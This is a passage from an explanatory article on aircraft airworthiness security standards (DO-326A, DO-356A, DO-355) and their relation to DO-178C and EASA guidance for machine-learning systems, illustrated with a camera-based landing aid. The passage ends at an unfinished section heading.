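# Airworthiness security standards and information security objectives for machine learning in aircraft

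## Aircraft certification, airborne software and deliberate interference

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI), meaning deliberate, unauthorised human action through electronic interfaces or data that could affect an aircraft. The term covers a passenger reaching the flight controls through the seat-back screen, for example, but excludes physical attacks such as cutting a cable. Manufacturers follow the process in DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), which is used alongside DO-178C (ED-12C), the older standard for assuring airborne software. Since 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers that add information security objectives for systems built with machine learning, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer.

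The security process is modelled on aviation's much older methods for handling failures and errors, and most of its terms make sense only to readers who know those methods.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

A manufacturer must show that a new type of aircraft meets the airworthiness rules before the regulator will certify it. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the general rule for the systems of large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way of meeting this rule. Engineers first list the failure conditions, such as the loss of every airspeed display at once. A failure condition is a state that results wholly or partly from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in or around it. Engineers then classify each condition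 by how much safety margin it removes, how much work it adds for the crew, and whom it injures or kills.

The class determines how rare the condition must be and sets the development assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously developers must develop the system or item concerned. For each class, the table lists the FAA's probability limit, the DAL and the number of DO-178C objectives at that level, as given in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

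| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more crew work | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew may not cope, serious or fatal injury to a few | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
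| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. If one catastrophic condition occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences over the fleet's life is 0.09. In addition, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

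Such figures suit parts that wear out, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever particular inputs trigger it. Exhaustive testing can find the mistakes in a simple system, but the FAA acknowledges that the number of possible states in a complex one makes such testing impossible or impractical. Regulators therefore accept development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

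Three families of standards cover this work. ARP4754, whose current edition is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it to break the aircraft's functions down into systems, and the systems into software and hardware items, with requirements and a DAL for each. DO-178C covers the software items and DO-254 the electronic hardware. The applicant proposes the levels in a certification plan, and the regulator must agree to them under the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011). Severity largely determines the level, but architecture can also affect it. In comments on a 2016 proposal by EASA, Airbus wanted the guidance to recognise that applicants can take credit for architecture, for example where independent channels back each other up.

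### How DO-178C works

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published DO-178C around the start of 2012. It contains objectives, suggested activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. Developers may substitute other activities if the regulator approves, but they must satisfy every objective for their software's level.

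Strictly speaking, DO-178C is a standard for correctness. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* reconstructs the safety reasoning that the standard leaves implicit. According to that reasoning, the system safety process supplies requirements that contain everything needed for safety, so software that meets them is safe enough. This holds only if the requirements are complete. If the system safety process misses a hazard or an attack, the software work will not reveal it.

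Developers first turn the system requirements for the software into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain in *Explicate ’78* that this step needs its own check because software could fully satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements did not accurately reflect what the system needed. From level C upwards, developers also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly. Some requirements arise during design and can't be traced to a higher-level requirement. Developers must send these derived requirements to the safety assessors, since a choice that looks harmless to a programmer may affect the aircraft's safety.

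Traceability links each level to the next in both directions. A reviewer can follow the requirements down to the code to confirm that the developers implemented all of them, and follow the code back up to confirm that a requirement justifies every piece of it.

Tests are based on the requirements, not the code, because a test based on the code tends to confirm whatever the code does. They cover normal operation and robustness against abnormal conditions, and some must run on the target computer.

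Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose the software deploys the spoilers on landing if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. At level C, every statement must run at least once, so one test with both conditions true is enough. Level B adds decision coverage, which also requires a test in which the spoilers stay retracted. Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes three tests here, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false in turn. Ten conditions joined in this way need at least eleven tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Holloway records that the committee chose the measure as a compromise because exhaustive testing was impractical. If the tests never reach some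 of the code, a test may be missing, or the code may have no requirement behind it and so perform a function that nobody intended.

Configuration management links all this evidence to the correct version of the product. Holloway and Graydon point out that without a unique label on each version, nobody could tell which software a test result described. Baselines give traceability a fixed reference. Problem reporting keeps track of known defects, change control spares developers from repeating the whole process after each correction, and archives let them rebuild an old version to investigate a fault. Developers must also control the compiler and other tools, because a different compiler version can produce different code from the same source. Load control ensures that only authorised versions reach the aircraft. EASA's guidance on using DO-178C, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), adds that software loaded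 in the field needs protection against corruption or partial loading, to a degree that suits its software level.

For many of these objectives, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why meeting them should be sufficient. Confidence in DO-178C comes largely from experience with conventional software, so it is less justified for other kinds of software.

### Machine learning

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) covers only offline supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that seems easiest to certify. Developers collect training examples xᵢ, such as camera images, each paired with the correct answer uᵢ, such as the position of the runway. They choose a model h_θ, often a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ, the weights. Training searches for weights that minimize the average error on the examples, (1/n)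 Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ), where L measures how far an answer is from the correct one. The developers then freeze the weights and install the model. Running it on new inputs is called inference.

The program that carries out inference is short and ordinary, mostly loops of multiplication and addition. Developers can trace it to requirements, and a handful of images may be enough to execute every line. This does not show whether the model finds runways, because that depends on the weights, and no single weight implements a requirement that a reviewer could read. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty back to the requirements themselves. Nobody can describe in words what a runway looks like in every light, in all weathers and through every imperfect sensor, so the images have to serve as part of the requirements. Errors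 in the data, such as mislabelled images, can then cause unintended behaviour that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent.

An attacker can intervene at several points in this life cycle. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. In model tampering, the attacker alters the model after training, in storage, conversion, loading or memory. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates an input at the time of use so that an unaltered model gives a wrong output. The manipulated input is called an adversarial input.

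Delseny and colleagues, who included engineers from Airbus, Safran and Thales, excluded cybersecurity from their scope. Aviation safety analysis had long excluded it too.

### Sabotage and the Boeing 787

Under section 25.1309, engineers have to consider external events such as lightning, icing and bird strikes. The FAA's definition of "external event" excludes "sabotage or other similar intentional acts", and the agency repeated that exclusion in 2024. The exclusion fits a method based on failure probabilities. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates gives a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰ that both fail in a given hour. That calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can send the same malicious message to both computers, because the failures are no longer independent. There is also no known failure rate for an attacker who chooses the moment and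 learns from earlier attempts.

When an aircraft's control networks were isolated from all others, an attacker generally needed physical access to the equipment, so protection relied on guards and locked doors. The Boeing 787, which the company applied to certify in March 2003, changed this. Its design connected three network domains: one for flight control and navigation, one for airline business, and one for passengers' entertainment and internet access. The aircraft could also communicate with outside networks by wireless and satellite links, and airlines would be able to send it new control-system software electronically.

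The FAA concluded that neither its regulations nor its safety assessment techniques addressed the vulnerabilities that might follow. In December 2007 it issued two special conditions, a legal instrument meant for novel designs. The first, in FAA (2007), dealt with access from outside the aircraft and required Boeing to identify and assess security threats and adopt strategies to reduce the risk. The second, in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008), set an absolute requirement that the design prevent "all inadvertent or malicious changes" to the other two domains from the passenger domain.

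Airbus objected that nobody could demonstrate this over the life of an aircraft, since threats evolve so quickly, and that only complete physical separation would comply. It proposed a risk assessment in which some residual vulnerabilities could be acceptable. The FAA agreed that its wording left no allowance but kept it, answering that technology existed for sharing resources safely. The agency was more flexible on outside access, where it adopted parts of Airbus's suggested text and accepted that residual vulnerabilities might need case-by-case judgement. Airbus had also asked when an identified risk counts as mitigated. The FAA had no general answer, only criteria it had worked out for the 787's particular network.

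Special conditions were a poor basis for regulating a whole industry. The FAA issued similar ones for the Boeing 747-8 in its *Special Conditions* (2010), and the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2013) for the 777 repeated that existing rules did not cover the problem. Meanwhile, the FAA had identified two committees, RTCA's Special Committee 216 and EUROCAE's Working Group 72, as the likely source of a general method. Their standards would introduce the threat condition as a counterpart to the failure condition, and the security assurance level (SAL) as a counterpart to the DAL.

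### Which documents bind

A special condition is legally binding for only one aircraft model, while a regulation binds everyone within its scope. The United States puts its detailed technical requirements, including section 25.1309, in regulations. European regulations are more general, and EASA issues the detailed requirements as certification specifications, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. These specifications bind a manufacturer once they form part of the certification basis for its product.

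An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is one way of meeting such requirements that EASA has agreed to in advance. Applicants may propose another, but under AMC 20-115D the alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and EASA must approve it. The American equivalent, the advisory circular, is also voluntary, though according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses that route must follow it in all applicable respects. Industry standards such as DO-178C have no legal force of their own. In practice, they become very influential once a regulator recognises them in an AMC or advisory circular, because an applicant who departs from them has to build the whole case for equivalence.

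A concept paper ranks below all of these. It sets out objectives that EASA expects to discuss with early applicants, but it is not binding, and following it does not carry the advance agreement that comes with an AMC. Vidot and colleagues expected that models trained before installation would need no change to the regulations, but they thought the AMCs and the standards lacked adequate guidance. EASA's concept papers were a first attempt to supply that guidance through what the agency calls learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence in a trained model, its data and its implementation.

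## The airworthiness security process up to 2018

RTCA's Special Committee 216 started work in 2007, and RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) lists Boeing as the committee's original requestor. In 2010 Special Committee 216 and EUROCAE's Working Group 72 published DO-326, their first description of a security process. In 2014 they replaced it with DO-326A and issued DO-355 (ED-204), for aircraft in service, and DO-356, a first guide to methods. DO-356A (ED-203A) followed in June 2018.

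The methods took longest because the committees could not agree on them. DO-356 and its European counterpart, ED-203, had the same title, but members openly called them the Honeywell method and the Airbus method, according to the minutes of a joint meeting in Toulouse (RTCA, 2017). The Honeywell method estimated how likely an attack was, and the Airbus method estimated how effective the protection was. Boeing disliked the situation and had drafted a third method. One FAA representative asked what the risk would be if regulators treated the documents as guidance and let companies develop their own solutions. By then the merged draft was 270 pages long, compared with 80 for DO-356, and it grew to 370 before publication.

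### Why security has its own documents

An attack rarely stays within one piece of software, so adding a security chapter to DO-178C would not have been enough. Someone might infect a maintenance laptop, use it to reconfigure a network gateway, and then send commands through the gateway to a flight computer. Different suppliers may have built the gateway and the computer, and each product could meet its own requirements, so only engineers who look at the whole aircraft can see the whole attack path.

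For this reason Torens, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, compares DO-326A with ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft and systems, in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards*. Torens finds that their scopes match much better than those of DO-326A and DO-178C, and concludes that manufacturers have to deal with security at the highest level of aircraft development. An FAA representative argued in Toulouse that security lies outside DO-178, which describes a process, and that the weakness was in the requirements. Blecken, Hintze and God write in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* that the software life cycle in DO-178C does not address security at all, and that the older practice of leaving security to detailed software design is no longer sufficient.

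Separate documents are a burden on the people who must use them. Torens counts 54 objectives in DO-326A and 39 in DO-356A, on top of the 71 in DO-178C, and close to 500 pages of new text. At the Toulouse meeting, one participant said it takes years to become a security expert and wondered how a company could train a safety engineer to be one.

### What IUEI covers

RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (DO-356A, 2018) defines IUEI as a circumstance or event that has the potential to affect the aircraft and arises from human action. The action involves unauthorised access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction of information or aircraft system interfaces. For example, a mechanic who knowingly loads an altered database has committed IUEI, whereas loading the wrong database by mistake is a maintenance error, which safety engineers already consider.

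The definition in DO-356A expressly includes the consequences of malware, which seems to cover an aircraft infected by chance, even if the malware wasn't written to target aircraft. It also includes forged data, so an attacker doesn't have to break into any equipment on board, and false data in a valid format may be enough. The definition also covers the effects of external systems on aircraft systems.

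The safety aspects of physical attacks are outside the scope of the process because they belong to aviation security, the subject of Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Business harm is also outside the scope, so the theft of passengers' card details matters only if the same weakness could endanger the aircraft.

The definition also leaves out electromagnetic disturbance, such as a transmitter that drowns out radio reception, as a matter of scope and not because such attacks are harmless. The Italian military regulator covers them separately in *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (Ministero della Difesa, 2020) by extending the existing analysis of strong radio fields. It accepts that a precisely timed pulse can change what a processor does, but considers such an attack more feasible in a laboratory than against an aircraft in flight.

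### From the certification plan to the evidence

The purpose of DO-326A is for the applicant to establish that the aircraft will remain in a condition for safe operation when someone interferes with it electronically. Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, quotes two conditions for this. The security risks must be acceptable, and the risk assessment must be complete and correct.

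The table sets out the process in seven steps. It draws on Butcher's report, which a British aerospace research programme commissioned, and on the official summary in EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020).

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plan | Certification rules, early scope and threat conditions | Plan for the regulator's approval |
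| Security scope | Architecture and interfaces of the aircraft or system | Assets, perimeter and environment |
| Threat conditions | Assets, severity classes from the safety assessment | Harmful effects, each with a severity |
| Threat scenarios | Threat conditions, entry points, known vulnerabilities, existing protection | Attack paths leading to each effect |
| Risk evaluation | Severity and difficulty of each scenario | Justification for acceptable risks, list of unacceptable ones |
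| Security measures | Unacceptable risks | Security architecture, requirements, assurance levels |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Finished measures, requirements, scenarios | Test results, record of vulnerabilities, final risk assessment, summary for the regulator |

Suppose an airliner can receive flight plans from its airline's operations centre over a wireless link. The crew can load a plan into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route.

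The applicant first writes a Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, which shows how it will meet the regulator's security requirements and includes the tests it intends to run. Butcher notes that the regulator must ordinarily approve the plan, unless attacks could have no safety effect or the applicant has negotiated an exemption for minor effects. The applicant already needs a rough idea of the scope and the threat conditions to know whether an exception applies, so the steps overlap in practice.

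The security scope consists of assets, a perimeter and an environment. Assets are the equipment and information that safe flight depends on, in this case the flight management system and its stored plans. The perimeter is the boundary around the assets. No Magic's *Security Scope*, documentation for a modelling tool that follows DO-326A, places it where control over security passes from one party to another. Every interface that crosses the perimeter is a possible entry point, including the wireless link and the port mechanics use to load databases. The environment is everything outside the perimeter that matters to security, such as the operations centre and its staff. Engineers have to make assumptions about it, for instance that the airline controls who can send flight plans.

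If engineers leave an interface out of the scope, they may miss every attack that uses it. The Italian directive therefore requires them to list all interfaces and justify any they leave out of the assessment. Hechelmann and Mannchen (2025) found in *Enhancing Airworthiness Security* that, in practice, scope definitions often exist only as text documents or as models too abstract to be much use.

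To define the threat conditions, engineers can start from the failure conditions that the safety assessors have already classified. In the example, one threat condition is that the aircraft follows a false route without the crew noticing. Suppose the assessors class this as hazardous. Its severity is the same whether a software error or an attacker causes it. The safety list may be incomplete for security, however, because an attacker can deliberately produce combinations that would hardly ever occur by chance. A Boeing representative raised this problem in Toulouse, asking how to classify the overall effect if someone could cause two minor effects at once.

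A threat scenario then describes how an attacker could cause the threat condition, including the entry point, the vulnerabilities exploited and the means needed. For example, someone might transmit a false plan over the wireless link, or an employee at the operations centre might secretly alter a genuine plan before it is sent. Engineers with good intelligence about attackers can work forward from known methods. Under the Italian directive, engineers without such intelligence assume that the harmful effect has happened and work backward through every chain of events that could have caused it.

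If the risk is unacceptable, the designers add security measures. For example, they could have the flight management system reject any flight plan without a valid digital signature, which only the operations centre can produce. An Airbus representative argued in Toulouse that a measure can also be a way of making existing software harder to attack, rather than a new function, though others saw this as a grey area. DO-356A recommends several layers of defence built on different technologies, so that an unfamiliar attack technique is less likely to defeat all of them.

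Finally, the applicant gathers evidence that the measures are effective. Engineers test them against their requirements, then under abnormal conditions, and then look for vulnerabilities that the requirements do not cover. They record what they find in a vulnerability dossier. Under AMC 20-42, the applicant must repeat the cycle of evaluation and mitigation until every remaining risk is acceptable.

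Early in the design, engineers make a preliminary security risk assessment of the aircraft and then one of each system. Once the systems exist, the engineers reassess them and use the results for a final assessment of the whole aircraft. Blecken and colleagues describe the process as running in parallel with system development and safety assessment, with information passing between them.

### Severity against difficulty

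Safety engineers judge a risk by how bad a failure would be and how often they expect it. When assessing attacks, EASA still considers severity but replaces expected frequency with the potential for attack or, inversely, "the difficulty of attacking". The Italian directive explains that ordinary probabilities are avoided because an intelligent attacker chooses the time and method, so an attack is not a random process.

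This choice undermines a familiar safety argument. Suppose a component fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failure is dangerous only during the last three minutes of a three-hour flight. Those minutes are one sixtieth of the flight, so the rate of dangerous failures is about 10⁻⁵ ÷ 60, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. An attacker who can disable the component at will can wait for the last three minutes, so the division by sixty no longer applies. Honeywell's representative acknowledged this problem in Toulouse when presenting the likelihood method, noting that the attacker gets to choose.

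An attack that works on one aircraft may also work on every other aircraft of the type, whereas a worn bearing in one aircraft does not make bearings fail in others. If the attack's inventor publishes it, people with far less skill can repeat it, a change that no historical rate would have predicted.

DO-356A therefore needs a measure of difficulty that does not pretend to be a frequency. Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, lists three factors in the scoring:

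- Preparation covers what the attacker must know beforehand, from public information to insider knowledge.
- The window of opportunity ranges from any time at all to particular phases of flight.
- Execution covers the skill and tools the attacker needs, from a layperson with standard equipment to an expert with custom tools.

The resulting protection score runs from 0 (no protection) to 30 (very high protection). Lomas, who works for a security testing company, adds that assessors must work out every route an attacker could take from one component to the next.

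The window of opportunity measures something different from the exposure factor in the calculation above. If a maintenance port has power only on the ground, the attacker has to gain access to a parked aircraft, which is a real obstacle. A short dangerous phase, however, offers no protection against an attacker who already has lasting control of a component.

Difficulty also combines differently from probability. Fault trees multiply the probabilities of independent failures that must all occur. In an attack tree from research slides by the FAA (2020), each step is scored by the capability an attacker needs to carry it out. If the attacker needs both of two steps, the combined difficulty is the higher score, max(D₁, D₂). If either step is enough, it is the lower score, min(D₁, D₂). The FAA's example ends with a malicious flight plan becoming active on the aircraft. Developing the plan requires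 a capability of 3, while defeating its verification and attacking the network each require 2, so the whole attack scores 3. Ten more required steps at level 2 would not change the score, since an attacker capable of the hardest step can presumably manage the easier ones. But an alternative route at level 1 would lower the score to 1. A risk assessment that overlooks one easy route can therefore greatly overestimate the difficulty of an attack, even if it scores every other route correctly.

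The acceptability table in DO-356A compares the severity of an attack's effect with the level of threat that remains after protection. An attack with no safety effect is acceptable however easy it is. The worse the effect, the harder the attack must be, and a catastrophic effect is tolerable only if the attack is extremely difficult. Designers can make an unacceptable scenario acceptable by making the attack harder or limiting its effect.

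In the flight-plan example, anyone with a suitable transmitter and published software might be able to send a false plan. An attack this easy is unacceptable when its effect is hazardous. A signature check would force the attacker to steal the airline's signing key or find a flaw in the check. The effect would still be hazardous, but the attack may then be hard enough for the risk to be acceptable. Alternatively, an independent monitor that alerts the crew to an unexpected route could make the effect less severe.

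The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk depends on the kind of aircraft. In an example from AMC 20-42, a threat condition with a major effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the threat, while the same safety risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

Scores of this kind rely heavily on judgement, and the committees had evidence of how far judgements can diverge. At an earlier meeting in Hamburg, members spent eight hours applying ED-203's effectiveness method to an example without reaching an answer, according to RTCA's minutes. The same example took the equipment maker Teledyne ten minutes with another approach. The only person present who knew the ED-203 method in depth, an Airbus security architect, could not explain how he had assigned the points. The trial suggests that a score means little unless the assessor writes down the reasons for it. It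 used an older edition, so it does not show that DO-356A fails in the same way.

A manufacturer can hardly give up numbers altogether, because it has to decide which risks to treat. The Italian directive calls probability estimates for attacks problematic and not entirely correct mathematically, but still proposes a way to estimate occurrence so that the analysis can proceed. DO-356A's difficulty scores are easier to defend, because an assessor can at least argue about the knowledge, access and tools that an attack requires.

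### Security assurance levels

The security assurance level (SAL) expresses how much confidence the applicant must establish in a security measure. This confidence matters because a programming error can let an attacker skip even a well-designed signature check. The SAL resembles the DAL, but it applies to the security measure and depends on the threat conditions that the measure guards against.

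Torens describes how severity determines the minimum level. The table also includes his count of the DO-326A certification plans that applicants should prepare or may negotiate with the regulator.

| Worst effect of the attack | Minimum SAL | Plans recommended | Plans open to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Major | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hazardous | 3 | 5, two of them with independence | 3 |
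| Catastrophic | 3, plus a second measure at SAL 2 | 5, two of them with independence | 3 |

For catastrophic effects, the two measures must be independent, diverse and isolated from each other. This is similar to the safety rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Two copies of the same signature check would not qualify, because one flaw would defeat both.

The SAL determines which assurance objectives the developers must meet. Blecken and colleagues distinguish objectives specific to security, such as searching for vulnerabilities, from objectives for disciplined development. The work extends from the whole aircraft down to individual software and hardware items.

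SAL 1 was controversial while the committees were drafting DO-356A. A Boeing representative complained in Toulouse that, as written, it seemed useless because it counted for nothing. He feared that suppliers would stop caring about security in systems with minor effects, even though an attacker might use such a system to reach a more important one. The objection is serious because a system's class describes the effects of its own failure, not what an attacker could reach through it. A risk assessment that follows whole attack paths can identify this risk if engineers keep the low-severity system in scope.

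Companies also wanted credit for security work they had already done. The French manufacturer Dassault asked for a table matching SALs to the evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The working group found the two scales hard to align. Source code review, for example, was an objective at SAL 3 but appeared in the Common Criteria only at level 4. EASA's representative suggested that applicants could propose an equivalence and negotiate it with the regulator.

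### Refutation

Ordinary verification checks that a product meets its requirements. A tester might confirm that the flight management system accepts a flight plan with a valid signature and rejects one without. An attacker is more interested in cases that nobody thought to include in the requirements, such as a signature field of ten million characters or a second plan that arrives while the system is still checking the first.

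DO-356A introduced the term "refutation" to describe the search for such cases. Butcher describes its aim as refuting the allegation that the product has exploitable vulnerabilities, which testers do in practice by trying hard to find some. DO-356A recommends keeping refutation separate from verification because refutation requires the attacker's point of view. Under the three refutation objectives, the applicant analyses the product for new vulnerabilities, tests how exposed they are in the security environment, and plans the tests and accounts for their results.

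The standard lists five kinds of activity. In penetration testing, specialists attempt actual attacks. In fuzzing, a program generates many unusual inputs and checks for abnormal behaviour. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, while dynamic analysis examines the software as it runs. Formal proof shows mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. Each can miss some flaws, so Butcher recommends combining them.

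Butcher gives an example of why the coverage measures in DO-178C are not enough. A set of tests achieves full modified condition/decision coverage, the measure for level A software, and reveals no errors. The testers then repeat the tests without resetting the software between them. Coverage is again complete, but the accumulated state causes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. Attackers can often exploit such an error.

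Once testers find an error, someone has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. DO-326A defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could trigger or exploit and that could result in a security breach. DO-356A warns that a defect may be known for years before anyone recognises that an attacker could use it. Butcher infers that developers should treat every known bug as at least a potential vulnerability. They can correct it, place a security measure in front of it, deal with it elsewhere in the aircraft, or argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Unless they correct the bug, the decision goes into the vulnerability dossier.

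DO-356A says developers may qualify a static analyser under DO-330, the standard for software tools, because an analyser that misses a vulnerability gives false confidence. Scripts that only carry out attacks do not need qualification.

DO-356A does not make clear how much refutation is enough. The British programme had identified this gap, and Butcher's report offers considerations for planning but no general stopping rule. Unlike requirements-based testing, refutation has no natural end, because a project has a finite list of requirements but no finite list of things an attacker might try. A search that finds nothing may also have been a poor search. The committees were still discussing the matter in September 2025. RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (2025) mentions a proposal for a dedicated appendix in the next edition, but the American committee was not ready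 to add the work to its programme.

### Aircraft in service

A certificate describes the aircraft as its manufacturer designed it, but many protections depend on what the airline does afterwards. The signature check in the example gives little protection if the operations centre leaves its signing key on a shared computer. Under AMC 20-42, applicants therefore identify the procedures their security case relies on, such as key management and monitoring, and include them in the instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

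DO-355 provides the guidance for this stage. Torens explains that it covers operation, support, maintenance and administration, through to the end of the aircraft's life. Its topics include airborne software, components, ground equipment, and the roles and training of the operator's staff. For each topic, it separates the responsibilities of the design approval holder from those of the operator.

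In 2017, a representative of GE Aviation objected that the drafts of DO-356A were inconsistent with DO-355 on the manufacturer's duties after certification. The committees considered removing the subject from DO-356A, expanding its coverage there, or writing a new document. Honeywell's representative thought the passages on managing new threats and vulnerabilities were probably the most controversial in that part of the draft.

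The participants also argued about whether aircraft should keep security logs. One reasoned that engineers should assume a protection will eventually fail if nobody can detect the failure. Others pointed to old systems that can store only a day of records and may have no way to transmit them. The participants added an objective to the draft requiring a capability to monitor the effectiveness of security measures. The European proposal had limited this objective to SAL 3.

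In September 2020 RTCA published a revised edition, DO-355A (ED-204A). Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, covers ground equipment and ground information systems connected with the security of the aircraft's networks. It allows operational and management measures as well as technical ones, so an airline might control a risk by restricting who may use a maintenance laptop. The revision also gives some guidance on operational and commercial effects, while DO-326A and DO-356A deal only with safety.

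## How the security process and DO-178C work together

Many security measures, such as checking a flight plan's digital signature, are largely software. Security engineers working to DO-326A decide that such a measure is necessary, developers working to DO-178C build it, and the security engineers then need evidence that it works. The example landing aid in EASA's machine learning guidance illustrates this exchange. It also contains trained neural networks, which fit poorly into DO-178C.

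### A camera-based landing aid

Annex 2 of the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning describes the Visual Landing System, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean. It helps pilots of small private aircraft land on hard runways by day in good visibility. The system finds runways in images from a camera on the nose. The pilot selects one, or the system takes the selection from the flight plan. The pilot flies the final descent, while a cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the correct path and how far above or below it, as a radio-based instrument landing system does.

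EASA divides the system's work into 22 functions. Neural networks perform only two of them, finding the runway in an image and calculating its geometry from a cropped image. Ordinary software performs most of the others, such as preparing the images, tracking the runway from frame to frame, filtering the position estimate and determining whether to enable the output.

EASA's example defines no threat conditions, so the security analysis that follows is illustrative. The assets on board are the guidance shown to the pilot, the camera and its data link, the ordinary software, the model file, and the loader that installs new software. Before delivery, the assets also include the training computers and the training images, each marked with the four corners of the runway.

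The threat condition is that the system shows plausible but false guidance during the final descent and the pilot does not notice. On a typical three-degree approach, an aircraft one kilometre from the touchdown point should be about 52 metres above it. False guidance that led the pilot down a two-degree path would put the aircraft at about 35 metres at that distance.

EASA assumes that the system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, and to more severe ones if it were connected to an autopilot. The example classes false guidance as hazardous. Losing the guidance would probably be less serious, because the pilot would notice. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) classes failure to detect the runway as major in a notional hazard table for a similar system. An applicant might also argue that false guidance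 belongs in a lower class, because a pilot in good visibility can look out of the window.

An attacker could bring about the threat condition in several ways:

- **Scenario A, altered training images:** someone changes images or corner markings before training, so that the network learns to misplace certain runways.
- **Scenario B, an altered model file:** someone changes the weights after training, for example during conversion for the aircraft's processor or on a maintenance laptop.
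- **Scenario C, a manipulated scene or camera feed:** someone changes what the network sees during the approach, either near the runway or on the link from the camera.

The ordinary software is open to a simpler attack, in which someone with access to the maintenance laptop could install a version that shifts the runway's tracked position by a few pixels. The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning, and the existing standards are well suited to dealing with this kind of attack. AIA (2022), the trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, warns in a white paper on software distribution that tampered software can endanger safety because aircraft electronics increasingly have no mechanical backup.

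### From severity to software requirements, and back

First, the safety assessors tell the security engineers how severe false guidance would be. If the laptop attack requires only ordinary programming skills and a borrowed laptop, the security engineers judge the risk unacceptable and propose that the aircraft accept only software packages with the manufacturer's digital signature.

This proposal becomes a system requirement, and under ARP4754 the system engineers allocate it to the loader's software. They also pass on the DAL, which is B for a hazardous effect unless the architecture justifies another level. Blecken and colleagues add that the software developers need the SAL, which is 3 in this case, because it determines the security assurance work. They also recommend that developers be able to reuse the threat scenarios.

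The scenarios help developers understand the purpose of a requirement, which can be lost as the requirement is passed down to them. For example, a developer told only to verify the signature before installation could do so with a program on the laptop, which the attacker controls in this scenario. Knowing the scenario, the developer will put the check on the aircraft.

Information also has to travel upwards, especially derived requirements, which have no parent requirement. For example, the loader's developers might decide to keep a backup of the previous version and restore it if power fails during loading. The safety assessors would probably approve, since the aircraft would always have working software. But an attacker could cut the power to bring back an old version with a known vulnerability. The manufacturer could stop the loader from restoring withdrawn versions, but then a failed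 update might leave the landing aid with no usable software, so the safety assessors would have to review the design again.

DO-178C requires safety assessors to see such requirements, but it does not mention a security assessment. An applicant therefore has to add the security review to its own procedures. Otherwise, a requirement that is harmless to safety but useful to an attacker could pass without any security engineer seeing it.

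Problem reports need the same double review. Butcher describes a static analyser that finds a possible overflow, which is unreachable because other software filters the data first. Developers might reasonably leave it unfixed, but if someone later relaxes the filter, the bug can become a vulnerability without any change to the faulty code. Whoever accepts the bug should therefore record that the decision depends on the filter.

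Blecken and colleagues found that ARP4754A and DO-178C define how ordinary requirements are exchanged between system and software, but that the security-related exchange is not described in comparable detail. They warn that misunderstandings can introduce vulnerabilities. Companies have kept asking regulators and experts how to apply the security standards. EUROCAE's *ER-042*, published in July 2026, collects short answers and longer discussion papers on DO-356A, but the answers do not change what counts as compliance.

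### Which evidence serves both standards

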